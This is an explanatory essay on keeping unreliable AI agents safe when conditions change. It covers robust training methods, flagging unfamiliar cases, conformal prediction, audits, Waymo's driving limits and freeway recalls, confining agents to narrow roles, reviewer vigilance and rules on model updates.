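A company that wants to use an AI agent despite its unreliability can train a less brittle model, try to catch the cases the model is likely to get wrong, or limit the damage its mistakes can do. Better training would be ideal, because a model that handles unfamiliar cases well needs fewer safeguards.

### Training for settings the model hasn't seen

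The surest way to make a model handle a kind of case is to include such cases in its training data, as the experiments with FourCastNet and CLIP showed. If the cases are rare or dangerous to collect, developers can simulate them, for example by darkening photographs, adding typing errors to messages or replaying a near-accident with the cars in other positions. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes the aim as covering possible shifts in advance. But simulation covers only the changes somebody thought of, so training a refund agent on many kinds of typing error does not prepare it for a new refund policy.

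Developers can also keep the same data and change what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. If the examples come from several groups, such as hospitals or countries, and R_g(h) is model h's error on group g, worst-group training looks for the model with the smallest

max over g of R_g(h).

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models. One is wrong 30% of the time in every group. The other is never wrong in half of the groups and wrong half the time in the rest, so its average error is 25%. Ordinary training selects the second model because its average error is lower, while worst-group training selects the first because its error in the worst group is lower. If the mix of groups later changes, the first model's error stays at 30%, while the second's could be anything from 0 to 50%. Worst-group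 training doesn't protect against errors in groups that were missing from the training data, and developers have to know which group each training example belongs to.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation to reduce reliance on shortcuts, such as colour in their experiment with handwritten digits. The method favours features whose relation to the answer is the same in every batch of training data. In the experiment, this was true of the digits' shape but not their colour. The method scored 66.9% on the test where a standard network scored 17.1%.

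These methods have done less well on data not designed to suit them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared them on DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that each span several settings. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of the specialised methods. The paper also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, because tuning it on the new setting uses information that a real developer wouldn't have.

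*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) list models' average accuracies at classifying pictures in a style they hadn't trained on. The pictures come from PACS and DomainNet, two datasets that each contain several styles.

| Training method | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 40.9% |
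| Worst-group | 84.4% | 33.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 83.5% | 33.9% |
| CORAL, which makes features from different styles statistically alike | 86.2% | 41.5% |

Ordinary training is still hard to beat. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested alternatives on software that uses a phone's motion sensors to infer what its owner is doing. None did significantly better than ordinary training overall in either of two kinds of test, and several did significantly worse in one of them. The best alternative was a better-tuned version of ordinary training, which gained 0.8 percentage points on average, a difference that could be due to chance. A likely reason for such results is that a few training settings aren't enough to distinguish stable features from shortcuts that happen to work in all of them.

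A known exception is when the same input has different correct answers in different settings. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proved that pooling all the data is then not the best approach. A model that also receives information about the setting can do better. For instance, if two countries have different refund laws, an agent trained on claims from both has to compromise between them unless it is told the customer's country.

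### Spotting unfamiliar cases and declining to answer

A model that can't handle a claim does little harm if the software detects the problem and passes the claim to a clerk. One way to detect it is to measure how far the model's internal representation of a new claim is from those of its training claims, and to flag any claim beyond a set distance.

Suppose 1% of an airline's claims are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct, and it misses ten unfamiliar claims. Even a correct flag doesn't show that the agent will make a mistake, since it may handle many unfamiliar claims correctly. The agent can also get familiar-looking claims wrong, as when it gives the old answer to a claim about a renumbered flight.

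The airline could instead have the agent hand the claims it is least confident about to clerks. How much this helps depends on how well the agent's confidence predicts its mistakes. Suppose the agent is wrong on 10% of all claims, and mistakes are three times as common among the least confident fifth as among the rest. If clerks take over that fifth, the agent's error rate on the rest is still 7.1%. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence often does a poor job of distinguishing their successes from their failures, so a gain this modest is realistic.

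### A guarantee and its condition

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence to produce a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate that the user chooses. The method works with any model, but a bad model produces large sets.

Suppose the agent gives a probability to each of three decisions: refund, voucher or refusal. The airline takes n = 9 old claims that it didn't use for training and whose correct decisions it knows. It gives each claim a score, which is 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the correct decision. In order, the scores are

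0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.90.

For α = 0.2, the airline calculates k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. This gives k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65. For each new claim, the set includes every decision with a score of at most 0.65, meaning a probability of at least 0.35. If the agent gives refund a probability of 90%, the set contains only refund, and the agent can go ahead. If it gives refund 48%, voucher 40% and refusal 12%, the set contains both refund and voucher, and a clerk decides.

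The guarantee depends on the old and new claims being exchangeable, which means that every order of the ten was equally likely. Claims sampled randomly from the same distribution are exchangeable. The new claim's score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the correct decision.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all claims. If half of the sets contain all three decisions, those sets always include the right one, and the other half can miss it 40% of the time without breaking the 80% guarantee. An airline that lets the agent act whenever the set contains a single decision can't assume that those decisions are right 80% of the time.

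The guarantee fails when conditions change. Suppose the airline has chosen α = 0.05, and its sets contain the correct decision for 98% of simple claims and 68% of messy ones. With the usual mix of 90% simple claims and 10% messy ones, the sets contain the correct decision for the promised 95% of claims overall. If a storm changes the mix to 40% simple and 60% messy, that share falls to 80%, but the software still reports 95%. Reweighting the old claims can restore the guarantee if the airline knows the new mix and the agent still decides each kind of claim by the right rules. Reweighting doesn't help when the policy changes. If the agent is confident that renumbered flights deserve a refund and the new policy says otherwise, its set for each of those claims will contain only the wrong decision.

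### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

A company can correct for such changes if it finds out quickly which decisions were wrong. One form of conformal prediction enlarges its prediction sets after each mistake and shrinks them slightly after each success, which keeps the long-run error rate near the target α even when the data shift. But an airline may learn of a wrong refusal only when the customer disputes it two months later, and may never learn of a wrong payment.

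Suppose the agent decides 1,000 claims a day and its error rate rises from 1% to 3%. By the time the first disputes arrive after 60 days, it has made 1,200 extra mistakes. The airline could watch for earlier signs, such as a change in the wording of claims or in the share the agent refuses. These signs can reveal a new mix of claims, but they also appear after harmless changes, and they may not appear at all when the claims stay the same but the correct decisions change.

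A random audit is more dependable. If clerks decide 50 randomly chosen claims a day, the airline should find about 5 mistakes in ten days at the old error rate and 15 at the new one. An alarm set at 11 mistakes would detect the change within ten days almost nine times in ten, and would go off in only about 1% of ten-day periods when the error rate had not changed. By then the agent would have made about 200 extra mistakes instead of 1,200. The clerks have to know the current policy and decide each claim before they see the agent's decision.

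### Where a robotaxi may drive

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the best-documented example of containment, because it has to tell regulators where its cars may drive and report what goes wrong. California requires it to state an operational design domain, the conditions in which its driving system is designed to work. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all road types, speed limits and times of day within a mapped area, in any rain or fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice widely covers the road. Waymo can tighten these limits at any time, and a car that encounters conditions outside them is supposed to bring itself to a safe state.

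The results on city streets are very good. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data.

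Waymo has been expanding quickly. In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It now serves 13 to 15 areas, depending on who counts them. Waymo acknowledges that each new area brings new uncertainty and risk, and it uses twelve criteria to decide whether its system is ready (Waymo, 2025).

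The safety comparison covers only surface streets in cities without much snow, so it can't show how the cars will do in a Denver winter. It leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on them, but that is where Waymo had its most serious regulatory trouble in 2026.

### Unusual conditions inside the limits

Waymo's recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe several situations that its cars handled badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its stop signals were still on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA says Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a temporary remedy.

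Failures in construction zones have been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which cars entered freeway construction zones. One happened in Phoenix on April 11, five there on April 19, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. In Phoenix the cars drove past signs for closed ramps. In the Bay Area they drove between cones, either because they failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

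Waymo's California statement doesn't exclude school buses, floods or roadworks, so all three were within its stated limits. A company can exclude snow because it knows in advance that snow is a problem and can check the forecast, but it can't exclude a condition it hasn't thought of or its cars don't recognise. Recognising a condition isn't always enough either, since the cars detected flooded lanes and still failed to stop.

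By one measure, the errors were very rare. Waymo told SFist (2026) that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have done so about 380,000 times in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, or about 29,000 times for every listed failure. However, the daily figure isn't limited to freeways, where failures may be more common.

But the failures weren't spread evenly. If failures occurred independently at a rate of 13 in 38 days, a day with five or more would happen about once every 90 years. Waymo had two such days in a month. Clusters would be expected in a fleet that runs the same software, because if one car misreads a set of cones, the cars behind it will probably misread them too. Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo began installing a fix on June 16 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

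The fix didn't solve the problem. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11 and called their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all of its markets. The company said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

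Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says the company was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

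The ban may make people less safe if it sends them back to human drivers, but there isn't enough evidence to know. If people cause serious-injury crashes on freeways at the same rate as in Waymo's comparison, 0.21 per million miles, Waymo would need about 14 million freeway miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so it would probably need more. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from older miles.

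The restriction has at least contained the problem. Waymo's cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, and the company tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

### Narrow roles for agents

Companies also confine office agents to particular jobs. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at Duke Energy, an American utility, that coordinate engineering simulations for planning the electricity grid. Engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. The bank has good reason for this, because if each of 75 agents were right 99% of the time and any mistake spoiled the memo, more than half of the memos would be spoiled.

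Lorica distinguishes between limiting what an agent may do and prescribing how it should work. The ride-hailing company Lyft has people handle sensitive matters such as fraud and safety, but it doesn't script every step its agents take, because overly rigid scripts can leave agents unable to handle situations developers didn't foresee.

Unlike the other safeguards, limits on actions hold even for inputs nobody anticipated. If the airline's payment software rejects any refund above $300 that a clerk hasn't approved, the agent can't pay out more than $300 on a claim by itself, however strange the customer's message. The airline would also need a daily limit on total refunds, since a thousand fraudulent claims at $300 each would cost it $300,000. Neither limit prevents wrong refusals, so the airline might let the agent approve small claims by itself but never refuse one.

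None of this shows how well such deployments work. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies that use the agents. His links for Duke Energy and DBS lead to announcements by Amazon and Google, which sell AI services.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Most of these arrangements rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. People are worse at this when mistakes are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It appears in tasks such as searching X-ray images for weapons or tumours.

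Inattention is part of the reason, but even a fully attentive reviewer has reason to let rare errors through. Suppose a clerk's suspicion of each decision follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct decisions and on 2 for wrong ones. If half of the agent's decisions are wrong, a clerk who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject everything above 1, and will miss 16% of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, a suspicious decision is much more likely to be correct, so the best cut-off rises to about 3.3 and the clerk will miss 90% of the errors.

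The airline could tell its clerks to keep rejecting everything above 1. They would then catch 84% of the errors but also reject about 19 correct decisions for each wrong one. This may be worthwhile if errors are very costly, but clerks who see so many false alarms are likely to become less suspicious. Improving the agent can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may also be inclined to accept it, especially if it has a fluent explanation.

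Managers can test reviewers by adding known errors to the work they check. Airport security systems do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. These tests measure how many errors reviewers miss and keep reviewers used to finding errors, but they cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to insert. Since people and models tend to fail at different things, the inserted errors should come from the AI agent's own past mistakes.

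Reviewers can also act too late or fail to recognise what is happening. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help with unusual situations. In May, a passenger posted a video of his Waymo driving through cones on a freeway. According to SFist, a second video showed that a remote operator had taken over the car before this began. It isn't clear what the operator could see or did, but having a person available didn't prevent the incident. A clerk can review a refund claim the next morning, but a remote operator may have only seconds to act when a car is at freeway speed, and stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous.

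### Retraining and the rules on updates

Regular retraining limits how far a model falls behind but doesn't keep it current. If outcomes take 60 days to arrive and the airline retrains once a month, the agent's newest examples are always between 60 and 90 days old. The airline has to put a policy change made yesterday into the prompt or ordinary software. It also has to repeat its safety tests after each update, because the agent's decisions can change even if its test score stays the same.

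For medical software, the law affects how often manufacturers can update a model. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review, which makes it easier to retrain a model regularly or tune it for a particular hospital. If an unforeseen shift requires a change outside the plan, the manufacturer may have to choose between a slow review and restricting how hospitals use the model.

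The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach, requiring high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust throughout their lifecycle and to allow effective human oversight. Providers must also help the people overseeing these systems stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Until then, companies can buy and use such systems in Europe without proof that they meet the Act's robustness standard, although other laws, including those on medical devices and product liability, still apply. An airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway, so its customers would depend on consumer law and the airline's own tests and limits.
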